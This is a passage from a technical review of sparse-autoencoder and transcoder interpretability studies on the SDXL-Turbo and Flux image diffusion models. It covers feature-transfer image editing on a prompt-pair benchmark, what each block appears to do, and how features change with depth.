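The prompts come from PIEBench, an older benchmark for editing images by changing the prompt. Each example has an original prompt and an edit prompt that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes".

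1. SDXL-Turbo generates an image from each prompt in four denoising steps, starting both from the same random noise.
2. Grounded SAM2, a tool that outlines whatever a phrase names, finds the bunny in one image and the pig in the other. These outlines are called masks.
3. The autoencoders of all four blocks give the features active inside each mask, and the ranking formula picks out the ones that distinguish the pig from the bunny.
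4. SDXL-Turbo runs the bunny prompt again. This time the program adds the pig's most distinctive features and subtracts the bunny's.

The result is a bunny that looks partly like a pig. Transferring more features, or transferring them more strongly, makes it look more like a pig.

In the later version of the paper, the program averages each feature over the mask before inserting it. Every position in the edited area therefore receives the same addition, although the addition can change between denoising steps.

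Edits that add or delete objects need a different comparison. If the edit adds flowers to a woman's hair, the original image has no flowers to mask, so the researchers applied the flowers' mask to both images. To delete a laptop from a lion's desk, they compared the laptop's region with the rest of the same image.

### The ranking formula

Let $s_\rho$ be the activation of feature $\rho$, averaged over the denoising steps and over the mask. Within each block, the score of a feature is

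$$r_\rho=\frac{s^{edit}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'}s^{edit}_{\rho'}}-\frac{s^{orig}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'}s^{orig}_{\rho'}} .$$

Each fraction is the feature's share of all activation in that block and mask. A positive score means the feature has a larger share in the edit image than in the original. The researchers compute the scores separately for each block, combine the four lists into one list of 20,480 scores, and rank them.

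The following numbers are invented. Block A has three features and block B has four.

| Feature | Activation in edit image | Activation in original | Share in edit image | Share in original | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| A2 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| A3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| B1 | 30 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| B2 | 30 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
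| B3 | 20 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| B4 | 20 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

If only one feature may be transferred, the formula selects A1, even though B1's activation rises by 20 and A1's by only 5. Training keeps all feature directions at the same length, so a feature's activation measures how much it contributes to the block update, and B1 changes its block's update four times as much as A1 does. The formula removes that difference by using shares of activation. It also gives higher scores to features in blocks that express a change through only a few features. Both blocks in the example shift 40% of their activation, but B spreads the shift over two features, so each scores half as much as A1. If three features may be transferred, two come from B, so the ranking of the blocks can depend on how many features are allowed.

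### How well the edits work

Surkov and colleagues wrote mask phrases for the first 50 examples of each category. They then discarded examples where SDXL-Turbo had not drawn everything relevant or Grounded SAM2 had not outlined it correctly. That left 20 to 47 examples per category, all of which the model and the masking tool handled well.

Each edited image gets two scores. LPIPS measures how different it looks from the original by comparing a neural network's representations of the two images. CLIP similarity measures how well it matches the edit prompt. A good edit raises CLIP similarity a lot while keeping LPIPS low.

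The researchers compared transferring features with two simpler methods. The first transferred MLP neurons, of which each block has 51,200. The second, activation steering, used no autoencoder. It added the edit image's average block update inside the mask and subtracted the original image's.

An earlier version of the paper reports that the features allow more fine-grained transfer than either alternative, but the later version reports no significant difference among the three in most categories. The table gives the later version's results by category, along with the block whose features the ranking selected most often.

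| Edit | Examples | Comparison at equal LPIPS | Block selected most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change object | 36 | Neurons ahead for larger changes | up.0.0 |
| Add object | 27 | Similar | up.0.0 |
| Delete object | 43 | Similar | up.0.0 |
| Change content | 21 | Features and steering ahead of neurons | up.0.0 |
| Change pose | 20 | No method works well | up.0.0 |
| Change colour | 30 | Features and steering ahead of neurons | up.0.1 |
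| Change material | 26 | Features and steering ahead of neurons | up.0.1 |
| Change background | 46 | Similar | up.0.1 |
| Change style | 47 | Features and steering ahead of neurons | up.0.1 |

The main advantage of features over neurons is that a transfer uses far fewer of them. In the interactive demonstration on EPFL's project page, a transfer uses either 1 to 64 features (at most 0.3% of those in the four blocks) or 1,000 to 64,000 neurons (up to 31%). A person can look through 64 features and see which block each one came from.

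Plain steering did about as well as the features, which is unsurprising because if an edit transfers every feature, their sum is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the block update. The edit then becomes plain steering plus some reconstruction error. The benchmark therefore gives no reason to think good edits need the features, but they are useful here because they can be counted by block.

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung et al., 2026) reused all 296 pairs and got a similar result. It compared several kinds of autoencoder with an intervention that simply adds the difference between the two regions' average activations. At equal LPIPS, the only statistically clear difference between methods was between two of the autoencoders.

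In the laptop deletion example, the object disappears from the mask but reappears elsewhere in the picture. Surkov and colleagues describe this failure as frequent, though the table doesn't show it. It probably happens because the prompt still mentions a laptop, and the edit changes the update only where the laptop used to be. CLIP similarity is probably a weak check on this, because a picture of a lion with a laptop still fits "a lion in a suit sitting at a table" quite well.

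Pose edits, by contrast, fail because adding the same vector everywhere inside a mask gives the network no information about where the legs should go.

### What the selection counts measure

Surkov and colleagues conclude from the counts that mid.0 "does not have a high causal impact on the generation". The counts can't establish this, because the formula compares activations in two finished generations and doesn't measure a feature's effect on the picture. The edits do involve intervention, but each one draws on the pooled list from all four blocks, so the LPIPS and CLIP results can't be attributed to any single block.

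Features selected for a category may not affect it when transferred. For pose, the ranking chose up.0.0 features most often, but transferring them did not change the pose. *D-Scope* (2026) cites earlier work that distinguishes what a feature responds to from what it does to the output, and that found choosing features by their effect can improve steering.

The counts still contain some information about the roles. The categories come from an existing benchmark, and a formula rather than a person picked the features. When the edit prompt changes a black raven to a white one, the features that change most tend to be in up.0.1, as expected if that block handles colour and texture. Material and style edits follow the same pattern. Background edits are harder to explain, because changing the woods behind a walking man to a city replaces trees with buildings, which changes more than colour and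 texture.

### Why down.2.1 is rarely selected

Surkov and colleagues call the low count for down.2.1 surprising, because its features have strong effects in their painting app. They do not resolve the conflict.

One untested explanation, inferred from the design, is that RIEBench holds composition fixed. The two images start from the same noise and have nearly identical prompts, so the bunny and the pig probably sit in about the same place at about the same size. A feature that sets the framing would then be equally active in both images and score close to zero. None of the nine categories involves a new layout, such as a close-up instead of a wide shot, and the method fails on pose, the closest category.

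The formula would also have trouble with layout if a category involved it. It averages over the mask, so a feature active on the left of the mask in one image and on the right in the other gets the same average in both.

This explanation works for composition narrowly defined as size, position and framing. But most down.2.1 features seem to represent kinds of things, and the ranking ought to select such features when an edit turns a bunny into a pig. The explanation also fits deletion poorly, because the ranking there compares two regions of one picture and shared noise plays no part.

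Something else must therefore be keeping the count down, and one possible cause is how widely the features activate across the image. The project page describes activation in down.2.1 and up.0.1 as "quite scattered" and in mid.0 and up.0.0 as more localized. A laptop feature that is active across the whole picture will have similar averages inside and outside the laptop's mask. That would favour up.0.0 over down.2.1 in object edits, but it doesn't explain why mid.0, which is also localized, is rarely selected.

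Timing could also contribute. When Surkov and colleagues steered the full SDXL model during different parts of denoising, down.2.1 features took effect earlier than up.0.1 features. RIEBench gives all four steps equal weight, so the other three dilute a difference confined to the first. As in the invented example, down.2.1 may also make large changes that the formula scales down, or may spread them over many features.

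The paired prompts may also help up.0.0, whose features seem to need a fitting context. The researchers think the pairs provide one, since a picture of a bunny already has a face where a pig's snout can go.

### Measuring one block at a time

Comparing the blocks' effects requires editing them separately. Baker (2026) did this in *ESSI* for 20 kinds of object, including birds, sandwiches and waterfalls, using one-step SDXL-Turbo and the autoencoders that Surkov and colleagues had trained. The main purpose was to find an efficient way to get from a named concept to the features that represent it. An appendix repeats the experiments for each of the four blocks.

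Baker's ranking formula is similar to RIEBench's, but it compares an object's region with the regions of the other 19 objects. It also ranks each block's features separately, so features from down.2.1 are not ranked against features from up.0.0. Baker compared this method with four others for choosing features.

For removal, the score is the average of two rates: how often a classifier no longer recognizes the removed object, and how often it still recognizes other objects in images that should not have changed. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. For insertion, the program adds an object's features to a picture of something else, such as sandwich features inside the outline of a bear. The score is the change in the classifier's output for sandwiches divided by the average change for the other objects, so 1 means that the edit affected sandwiches no more than anything else. (It ignores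 the sign of the change, so an edit that made the picture less sandwich-like could also score well.)

The ranges below cover the different ways Baker set the strength and the four selection methods Baker ran in every block. They leave out the fifth method, CASL, which did poorly in the only two blocks where Baker ran it, down.2.1 and mid.0.

| Block | Selection in RIEBench | Insertion score | Removal score |
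|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Rare | 1.40–2.64 | 0.80–0.96 |
| mid.0 | Rare | 0.71–1.13 | 0.69–0.81 |
| up.0.0 | Most often for objects, content and pose | 0.75–1.54 | 0.77–0.94 |
| up.0.1 | Most often for colour, material, background and style | 0.79–1.82 | 0.61–0.80 |

For insertion, down.2.1 has the highest score in all twelve combinations of method and strength. For removal, its lead over up.0.0 is much smaller. It has the highest score in four of the eight combinations and up.0.0 has the highest in three, with one tie.

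The block with the strongest measured effect on adding objects is down.2.1, although RIEBench selected up.0.0 most for this task. This is good evidence that down.2.1's low selection count reflects how RIEBench picks features, not how much influence the block has. The tests also differ in that Baker inserts objects into unrelated pictures, where up.0.0 features may lack the context they need, while RIEBench inserts them into pictures that already nearly fit. Both results could be right if down.2.1 is better at introducing an object and up.0.0 is better at altering one that is already there.

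Baker calls the block comparison preliminary. It uses a single random seed, and the strength of the edit was set separately for each block, so the scores are not based on edits of equal strength. It also tests only objects, not colour, texture or layout.

Features in mid.0 are poor at inserting objects, which is consistent with the weak steering effects described earlier. But the block's removal scores are well above 0.5, so its features can affect whether an object appears. RIEBench's low count for mid.0 therefore does not show that the block is inert.

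### Which roles the test supports

RIEBench adds the most support for the role assigned to up.0.1. Its features were selected most for colour, material and style, which agrees with the ablations, the style-transfer work and the colour measurements. The label is still incomplete, given the background edits.

The test suggests that up.0.0 does more than add detail. Its features were selected most often even when the edit replaced a whole animal or added a new object, and Baker found them nearly as good as down.2.1's for removing objects. Surkov and colleagues use the "detail" label broadly in their introduction, crediting the block with adding, deleting and changing objects. The narrower idea that up.0.0 refines what is already there comes mainly from inspecting its features and steered images.

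The case for down.2.1 as a composition block still depends on qualitative evidence from the ablation and from *InstantStyle*. None of RIEBench's edits test it. A fair test would use pairs of prompts that arrange the same objects differently and measure where the objects end up. The evidence that down.2.1 influences which objects appear is stronger, since it includes Baker's measurements.

Surkov and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 slides no longer use the word "composition" and label down.2.1 "Change style / add object". RIEBench selected other blocks for both tasks, up.0.1 for style and up.0.0 for adding objects. Baker's results support the slides' label for adding objects, but the evidence for style comes from a few hand-picked features.

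The editing test provides no evidence for or against the proposal that mid.0 encodes low-level semantics. That proposal is based on people's interpretations of what the block's features respond to.

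## Sparse autoencoders on Flux

The roles proposed for SDXL-Turbo's blocks come from comparing autoencoders that one team trained in the same way on four blocks. No comparable set exists for Flux yet. Surkov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a single Flux block and present the results as a hint that their method also works on transformers. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders at four depths, but on the residual stream instead of block updates. They studied the features closely at only one depth.

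Both teams found features that a person can recognize and that change the image when added. Neither team compared what features at different depths depict or cause, so their results don't show whether different Flux blocks have different roles.

| | Surkov and colleagues | Shabalin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Update of block 18, image tokens | Residual stream after blocks 9, 18, 28 and 37 |
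| Token grid | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |
| Training vectors | About 410 million | 30 million |
| Dictionary | 12,288 features, 20 active per position | 64,000 features, 64 active (the version tested for interpretability) |
| Place of steering | After every block from 18 on | At a single layer, mostly 18 |

### The update of block 18

Surkov and colleagues ran FLUX.1-schnell in one step on a million prompts from LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images. They recorded what block 18 added to the image tokens and kept a random tenth of the positions, which gave 410 vectors of 3,072 numbers per image. As with SDXL-Turbo, the dictionary has four times as many features as each vector has numbers.

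The autoencoder takes the block's whole update as input, so a feature may represent information that attention brought in from the prompt or another part of the image, or something the MLP computed locally.

The team chose block 18 because its activation vectors were longer (had higher norms) than those of other layers. Experiments with removing layers, swapping activations between runs and simple steering also suggested that block 18 has a high impact, though the paper doesn't give their results. High impact is only weak evidence of what kind of work a block does.

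Block 18 may also be unusual. It is the last block with separate weights for text and image, and Shabalin and colleagues found that the norm of the text stream jumps there. They suggest the jump may mark a distinct stage of processing. Block 18 may therefore not be representative of the other 56 blocks, even if its features are easy to interpret.

To steer with a feature, Surkov and colleagues multiply its direction $\mathbf f$ by a strength $\alpha$ and add it to the output of block 18 and of every later block:

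$$x_{out}^{(\ell)\prime}=x_{out}^{(\ell)}+\alpha\,\mathbf f,\qquad \ell=18,19,\dots,56 .$$

Each block's output is the next block's input, so the additions accumulate. If the later blocks did not respond to the change, the additions to the stream would total $39\,\alpha\,\mathbf f$. In SDXL-Turbo, the same team changed the update of only one block.

The reported results are high quality. The features were learned from one block's update in one-step generation, but they also control the image in four-step schnell and in FLUX.1-dev with 25 steps. However, 38 of the 39 additions come after block 18, so the effect on the image can't be credited to that block. Adding the feature after one block at a time would show which additions matter.

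### The residual stream at four depths

Shabalin and colleagues also used one-step schnell, but at 256 × 256 pixels to save compute. They trained autoencoders at layers 9 and 18 of both the double-stream and single-stream parts. These are blocks 9, 18, 28 and 37 when counted from 0 through the whole model.

At an image token, the stream after block $\ell$ is the model's input plus everything that the blocks so far have added:

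$$x^{(\ell)}=x^{(in)}+\sum_{m=0}^{\ell}\Delta^{(m)} .$$

Suppose block 3 adds 5 units in a "hat" direction, block 12 adds 2 more, and block 18 adds none. An autoencoder trained on the stream after block 18 can find a hat feature with an activation of 7. One trained on block 18's update finds no hat feature, because the update has no hat component. If block 18 instead subtracted 7 units, the stream would have no hat component left, but the update autoencoder could still represent the removal as a feature pointing in the opposite direction.

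This makes stream features a weaker test of a block's role. They describe the information available to the next block, but a feature found after block 18 may come from any of the first 19 blocks, and one found after block 37 may come from any of the first 38.

Comparing two stream dictionaries helps only a little in identifying what the blocks between them add. Earlier work cited in *D-Scope* found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts can learn different features, so a feature may be missing from one dictionary by accident. A feature that appears in the dictionary for block 18 but not in the one for block 9 therefore may not come from the nine blocks between them.

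The four sites would suit a better test, because they are nine or ten blocks apart. Subtracting one stream from the next gives the combined update of the blocks in between, for example

$$x^{(18)}-x^{(9)}=\sum_{m=10}^{18}\Delta^{(m)} .$$

Nine Flux blocks have nearly as many transformer layers as one of the studied SDXL blocks. An autoencoder trained on the change that nine consecutive blocks make to the streams would be the closest Flux equivalent of the SDXL-Turbo dictionaries, but Shabalin and colleagues trained theirs on the streams themselves. They also trained none in the last 19 blocks, a third of the model. If Flux worked like SDXL-Turbo, those blocks would be the first place to look for a stage that fills in colour and texture.

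### Uneven variance and dead features

The first autoencoders that Shabalin and colleagues trained on Flux explained more than 60% of the variance, but over 99% of their features were dead, meaning they almost never activated. Adding a loss term that usually revives dead features did not solve the problem. Fewer than 1,000 features survived, and these seemed interpretable.

They propose that the cause is anisotropy, meaning that the activations vary far more in some directions than in others. In Flux, a few dozen directions out of 3,072 contain most of the variance, which they say would be unusual in a language model. Representing the other directions then does little to reduce the squared error that an autoencoder is trained to minimize.

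For example, if activations vary along only two directions, with standard deviations of 100 and 1, the variances are 10,000 and 1. An autoencoder that reproduces only the first direction explains 99.99% of the variance, even if the second contains all the information that distinguishes a hat from a scarf.

Shabalin and colleagues corrected this by whitening the activations before training:

1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently of one another, in the sense of having zero correlation. The program rotates each vector so that these directions become its coordinates.
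2. It divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all of them vary equally.
3. It subtracts the mean of each coordinate.

In the two-direction example, both variances are now 1, so an autoencoder that ignores one direction explains only half of the total variance. In Flux, whitening reduced the share of dead features to less than 30%. After training, the program reverses the three steps to map a reconstruction back to the original stream.

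Standardizing the original coordinates without the rotation worked about as well. This fits an observation the researchers call perplexing, that the large variances lie along individual entries of the vector rather than mixtures of them. These entries might encode position, the noise in the latent image or a summary from CLIP, but nobody has established which.

The drawback of whitening is that it gives directions with tiny variance the same weight as those with huge variance, whether or not the model uses them much. The resulting dictionary may therefore misrepresent how much of the stream is devoted to objects, textures or anything else.

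Whitening removes the average activation and evens out the variances at the same time, so it is also unclear which change helps. *D-Scope* trained 150 autoencoders on two smaller diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. Starting the autoencoder's offset at the average activation increased the share of features in use in every matched comparison. A large constant offset in Flux's activations might therefore explain some of its dead features.

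### Reconstruction by depth

Shabalin and colleagues report reconstruction quality by layer only in a plot, and conclude that it remains high across the layers they tried. High reconstruction quality means the method can be used at those layers, but it doesn't show whether the features differ between them.

The early Flux autoencoders also show that such a score can be misleading when a few directions dominate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models by separately scoring the part of the activation outside the direction with the most variance. A version for Flux would probably have to exclude a few dozen directions.

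*D-Scope* gives a fuller comparison across depth for its two models, although neither is an MM-DiT like Flux or SD3. The table shows the results for one type of autoencoder, which has 18,432 features, 64 of them active at each position, and an offset initialized to the average activation. "In use" is the share of features that were active at least once in the preceding 256,000 training tokens.

| Layer | SANA-Sprint, variance explained | SANA-Sprint, in use | Nitro-1-PixArt, variance explained | Nitro-1-PixArt, in use |
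|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 35.0% | 99.97% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 98.1% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| 14 | 96.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| 20 | 90.9% | 100.0% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| 26 | 85.4% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 100.0% |

In all 30 matched pairs of autoencoders, layer 26 is harder to reconstruct than layer 2 and uses more of the dictionary. This is evidence that depth matters in transformers only in a weak sense, because every block adds something to the residual stream, which the autoencoders reconstruct. We would expect a richer stream at layer 26 even if all the blocks did the same kind of work. The comparison also measures the quality of the dictionaries, not what their features depict.

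### What the features at layer 18 look like

For their closer study of layer 18, Shabalin and colleagues used Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to name the features. The model received images with a feature's active area painted blue and described what they had in common. In a separate step, it received one image at a time and scored how well the description fitted, from 0 to 1.

Autoencoder features generally scored higher than single MLP neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well. The researchers warn that the scoring procedure may give high scores to simple properties such as colour. They ran it only at layer 18, so there are no scores from other layers to compare.

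The most useful evidence on specialization comes from comparing two methods on the same layer. Alongside the autoencoders, the team tested ITDA (inference-time decomposition of activations), which builds its dictionary from actual activation vectors, adding a vector whenever the current dictionary reconstructs it poorly. ITDA's interpretability scores were similar to those of the autoencoders, and it generally reconstructed activations better at a similar dictionary size.

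Yet when the researchers inspected the features themselves, they found that ITDA features mostly captured colours, textures and regions of the image, while autoencoder features captured more concrete things, such as hats and faces. Someone who had only one set of features might therefore describe layer 18 as handling either style or objects, depending on which method produced them.

The SDXL-Turbo comparison partly avoids this problem because all four of its autoencoders used the same method. A comparison between an SDXL block and a Flux block would need the same precaution. The two Flux studies differ in what they trained on, the image size, the dictionary size and how they handled uneven variance.

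### Steering that depends on the prompt

Shabalin and colleagues steered image generation by adding a feature's direction to a chosen area of the image at the layer where they had trained the autoencoder. The effect often matched what the feature responded to, but only when the prompt already suited the feature. For example, an anime-style feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for a prompt like "A person".

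Subtracting features was harder still. It worked in some cases, but removed only small details and required much more complex prompts. The contrast with SDXL-Turbo's down.2.1 is large, since subtracting a single feature there could remove the people from a party. (The doses differed, and neither team measured how often subtraction succeeds.)

Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later Flux layer has little effect unless it relates to what earlier layers have produced. If that is right, layer 18 refines an image that the first 18 blocks have largely laid out. The closest parallel in SDXL-Turbo is up.0.0, whose features also seem to need a fitting context.

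I doubt the parallel is close. The up.0.0 features mostly concern small parts of objects, whereas the Flux example concerns style. In SDXL-Turbo, style features are mainly in up.0.1 and depend much less on context. The anime feature therefore resembles up.0.1 features in content but depends on context as up.0.0 features do.

There are other explanations for the weak effect. After layer 18, Flux has 38 more blocks in which image tokens can attend to the text tokens, so a prompt about a person may override a single change towards anime. Surkov and colleagues add their features again after each of those blocks, which might prevent this, though they do not test how well a feature works when the prompt doesn't suit it.

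The training conditions may also matter, because the autoencoders were trained only on activations from pure noise in one-step generation, while the published steering examples use seven steps. The researchers added features only during the first five steps because steering throughout caused visible artifacts. A direction learned at the start of denoising may work less well once the image has taken shape.

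None of these explanations is specific to layer 18. One would have to steer at several depths, with matching and unrelated prompts, to find out whether dependence on the prompt is a sign of a later stage. If features at layer 9 could add new content to any picture and features at layer 37 could only modify what was already there, Flux would have something like the sequence proposed for SDXL-Turbo.

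### Other autoencoders on transformer image models

Later work has trained more autoencoders without making this comparison. In *PEAK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used autoencoder features to make image models forget a concept. They trained an autoencoder on the activations of a selected block, then fine-tuned the model so that the concept's features no longer became active. Most of their tests were on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net, where they tried several blocks and chose one for removing styles and another for removing objects and nudity. They also applied the method to FLUX.1-dev, but an autoencoder on one selected block cannot show how Flux blocks differ.

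Some autoencoders for these models work on the text input rather than the image network. Shabalin and colleagues point out that Kim and Ghadiyaram's *Concept Steerers* (2025), which covers both SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1-dev, works on the text encoder. A supervised autoencoder for SD3.5 from February 2026 likewise works on prompt embeddings. These methods can change what the image network is prompted to generate, but they provide no evidence about which of its blocks generates it.

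There seems to be no published autoencoder trained on image activations from FLUX.2, SD3 or SD3.5, although such work is easy to miss. The closest substitutes are the transcoders that Mazur and colleagues trained on MLP updates in Flux's double-stream blocks and in SD3.5-medium. Transcoders leave out what attention contributes, but they separate what a block's MLP adds from what was already in the residual stream.

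## How features change with depth in Flux and SD3.5

In SDXL-Turbo, the block that sets composition runs before the one that adds colour and texture. In the closest published test on Flux, the order appears to be reversed. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders, sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input, on most of FLUX.1-schnell's double-stream blocks and inspected features at three depths. The image features they describe respond to edges and colours in an early block, to parts of objects in a middle block, and to the scene's layout and setting in the last double-stream block.

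The contrast with SDXL-Turbo is probably smaller than it looks, because all three blocks are in the first third of the model. The same paper also reports experiments that change colour, style and position by steering features, and these do not follow the sequence from colour to layout. The paper first appeared in June 2026. A later revision added blind labelling of the images and repeated part of the work on FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5-medium. (In these models, "layer 12" and "block 12" mean the same thing.)

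### What a transcoder learns

For a token vector $x$ entering the MLP at timestep $t$, the transcoder computes

$$\tilde x=x\odot(1+\text{scale}(t))+\text{shift}(t),\qquad z=\text{ReLU}(W^{enc}\tilde x+b^{enc}),$$

$$\text{TC}(x,t)=W^{dec}z+b^{dec}=\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf f_i+b^{dec}.$$

The first step lets the transcoder adjust to the denoising step. The second produces the feature activations $z$, and the third adds up the features' directions $\mathbf f_i$. Training brings the result close to the MLP's true output and penalizes the sum of the activations, which keeps most of them at zero.

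Each feature therefore has two directions. A row of $W^{enc}$ determines what activates it, and a column of $W^{dec}$ is what it adds to the MLP's output. The two need not represent the same thing, which matters for the comparison with SDXL-Turbo, whose features represent what a block added. If a transcoder feature is active on red objects, the MLP detects red there, but an earlier layer or the same layer's attention step may have supplied it.

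Each transcoder has 49,152 features, 16 times the length of the token vector. At the end of training, between 82 and 605 features were active per image token, depending on the layer, and the transcoders left 4% to 30% of the variance in the image stream's MLP outputs unexplained. For the text stream, they left at most about 1% unexplained. Mazur and colleagues released one transcoder per stream for each of layers 0 to 15 and layer 18, but none for layers 16 and 17 or the 38 single-stream blocks.

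The researchers tested the transcoders together by substituting them for all 32 MLPs in layers 0 to 15. The images kept their overall composition, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. The transcoders may miss part of what these layers contribute to texture, in which case anyone interpreting their features would underestimate that contribution. Or fine detail may just be the first thing to change when small errors enter any part of a network.

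### Tracing where a feature's input comes from

Researchers can also use transcoders to trace which earlier features activated a later one. The result is an attribution graph for one prompt and one denoising step. Each node is a feature, and each edge shows how much one feature contributed to another's input.

1. The program runs Flux normally and records the attention weights, the scaling factors used in normalization, and the error each transcoder makes.
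2. It holds all of these fixed and replaces each MLP with its transcoder plus the recorded error. On this prompt, the modified model gives the same output as the original, apart from rounding.
3. With those quantities fixed, every path from an earlier feature to a later feature's input is linear. The program can therefore calculate each contribution separately.
4. It repeats the calculation for the most influential sources, then for their sources, up to 1,000 features, and removes the weakest nodes and edges.

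Let $h^*$ be the target feature's input just before the ReLU, and $b_{\text{eff}}$ the part of it that does not depend on any source. Then

$$h^*-b_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{\text{sources}}A_{\text{source}},\qquad A_{\text{feature}}=z\,w .$$

Here $z$ is the earlier feature's activation. The weight $w$ measures how much of that feature's output reaches the target through the gates, the residual connections and the fixed attention weights. A negative $w$ means the earlier feature suppresses the target.

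Suppose that a feature for red image regions has $h^*=12$ and $b_{\text{eff}}=2$, which leaves 10 to explain. These numbers are invented:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text feature for "red" | 3 | 2 | +6 |
| Text feature for "tomato" | 2 | 1.5 | +3 |
| Text feature for "white" | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Transcoder errors | | | +2 |
| Original token vectors | | | +1 |
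| Total | | | 10 |

The split is exact until the program starts dropping small contributions, but much of the input can still be impossible to interpret. In 86 graphs that the researchers checked, features accounted for an average of 84% of the input to targets in the text stream, but only 46% for targets in the image stream. Another 30% of the image targets' input came from error nodes, which combine transcoder errors with features that the program left untraced because of its limit on tracing.

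The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. To check the graphs, the researchers removed one feature at a time from the original Flux and measured the effect on other features. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.69 for image targets and 0.56 for text targets, where 1 would be a perfect match.

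### Image features at layers 6, 12 and 18

To find features worth describing, Mazur and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through schnell and selected 256 features from each transcoder, one in 192. They scored each feature $f$ with

$$\text{score}(f)=\max_t\; Z_t(f)\,\sqrt{q_t(f)} .$$

$Z_t$ measures how far the feature's highest activation at step $t$ lies above its average, in standard deviations, and $q_t$ is the share of prompts for which the feature is among the 128 most active. A feature that peaks 10 standard deviations above its average and makes the top 128 for 4% of prompts scores $10\times\sqrt{0.04}=2$. One that peaks only 2 standard deviations above its average but makes the top 128 for 64% of prompts scores $2\times\sqrt{0.64}=1.6$.

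This formula favours features with sharp peaks, so a feature that is moderately active in most pictures, such as one for general lighting or an overall colour cast, would tend to score low. SDXL-Turbo's up.0.1 has features for light and shadow, and a similar feature in Flux might score too low to be selected.

The researchers then looked at each selected feature's five strongest prompts. The table summarizes what they found. Its last two columns are calculated from the two models' layer counts. The first shows what share of Flux's 57 layers have run by the end of each layer, and the second shows which SDXL-Turbo block is running when the same share of that model's 70 transformer layers have run.

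| Flux layer | Image features | Text features | Layers run | SDXL-Turbo block at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Edges, lines, grids, plain colours | Phrases, actions, spatial relations | 12% | down.2.0 |
| 12 | Objects and their parts, reflections, shadows | Names, quantities, some end markers | 23% | down.2.1 |
| 18 | Supporting surfaces, outlines, type of setting | Mostly end markers and first words | 33% | End of down.2.1 |

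At layer 6, one feature is active on the vertical edges of monitors, bottles and doorframes, and another on thin hanging cables. A third is active on red things such as life vests and plastic buckets. Feature 2366 is active only along the border where a red region meets a blue or green one, whatever the objects are. The colour features are strongest in the first two of schnell's four denoising steps, and the line and grid features in the last two.

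Layer 12 has the most features for recognizable objects, including bicycles, cat eyes, noses, beards, the necks of wine bottles, and hands gripping something. Three other features concern light. One is active on reflections but not on the reflected object, one on whole cast shadows, and one on the boundary between light and shadow. The researchers take these three features as a sign that the model represents the scene's geometry at this layer.

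At layer 18, feature 47900 is active on the surface that supports the scene, such as a table or floor, and is strongest in the first denoising step. Feature 18830 follows the right-hand outline of the main object without covering the object itself. Another feature responds to tiled walls and bathrooms, and a fourth responds to cityscapes.

Mazur and colleagues conclude that abstraction "grows monotonically with depth". This is a strong claim, given that they studied only three layers and didn't measure abstraction. They selected 768 image features but describe only 21 individually (7 at layer 6, 10 at layer 12 and 4 at layer 18). They don't report how many of the others fit each description, and nobody labelled the features without knowing which layer they came from. Only two of the four examples at layer 18 clearly concern layout.

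Their own experiments use colour features well past layer 6. Features for red regions appear at layers 9 and 10, and one for brightly multicoloured images appears at layer 10. So colour features persist as object features emerge. Counting feature types at every layer would show whether their proportions change, and the transcoders needed for this already exist for layers 0 to 15.

*Seg4Diff* (2025) provides some independent evidence that the middle double-stream blocks represent objects. It measured how well different layers can be used to segment an image into the things that words describe. Layers 12 and 17 stood out in FLUX.1-dev, as did layer 9 in SD3 and SD3.5. The layer 12 result fits the transcoder features, and the layer 17 result suggests that object information is still easy to find just before layer 18, where the published examples are mostly about layout and setting. The residual-stream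 autoencoders discussed earlier also have features for hats and faces at layer 18.

### The text stream loses its word content

Text features change more clearly over the same span. At layer 6, nearly every feature displayed matched an identifiable word, phrase or topic, such as "crochet teddy bear", taking a photograph, or things stacked on each other. One was active for Irish flags, Mexico and Santa Claus, apparently because all three suggest green, white and red.

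At layer 12, some features cover broader categories. One is active on people's names and another on phrases such as "Four photos". But one feature is active only on the end-of-sequence token, a marker that follows the last word of the prompt. At layer 18, features for this token dominate. Features active on the first token, usually the article "A", are also common, while features for content such as food are rare.

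The researchers suggest that attention has by then copied the content into the image stream, and that the late text stream uses the marker positions to collect global information. This fits the growth of object features in the image stream, but the researchers did not test it directly. One could block attention from text to image after layer 12 and check whether the picture still matches the prompt.

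The training data might also contribute. Flux pads every prompt to 512 text positions, so most of the text vectors used for training came from padding, and a dictionary trained on them might use many of its features for markers. This can't easily explain the change with depth, though, because the layer 6 transcoder was trained on the same kind of data and its displayed features were about words.

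This trend does not occur in SDXL-Turbo, whose text vectors stay fixed, so a block near the end of the network has the same direct access to the word "red" as one near the start. In Flux, a later block may have to rely more on what the image stream already contains.

### Whether the order is really reversed

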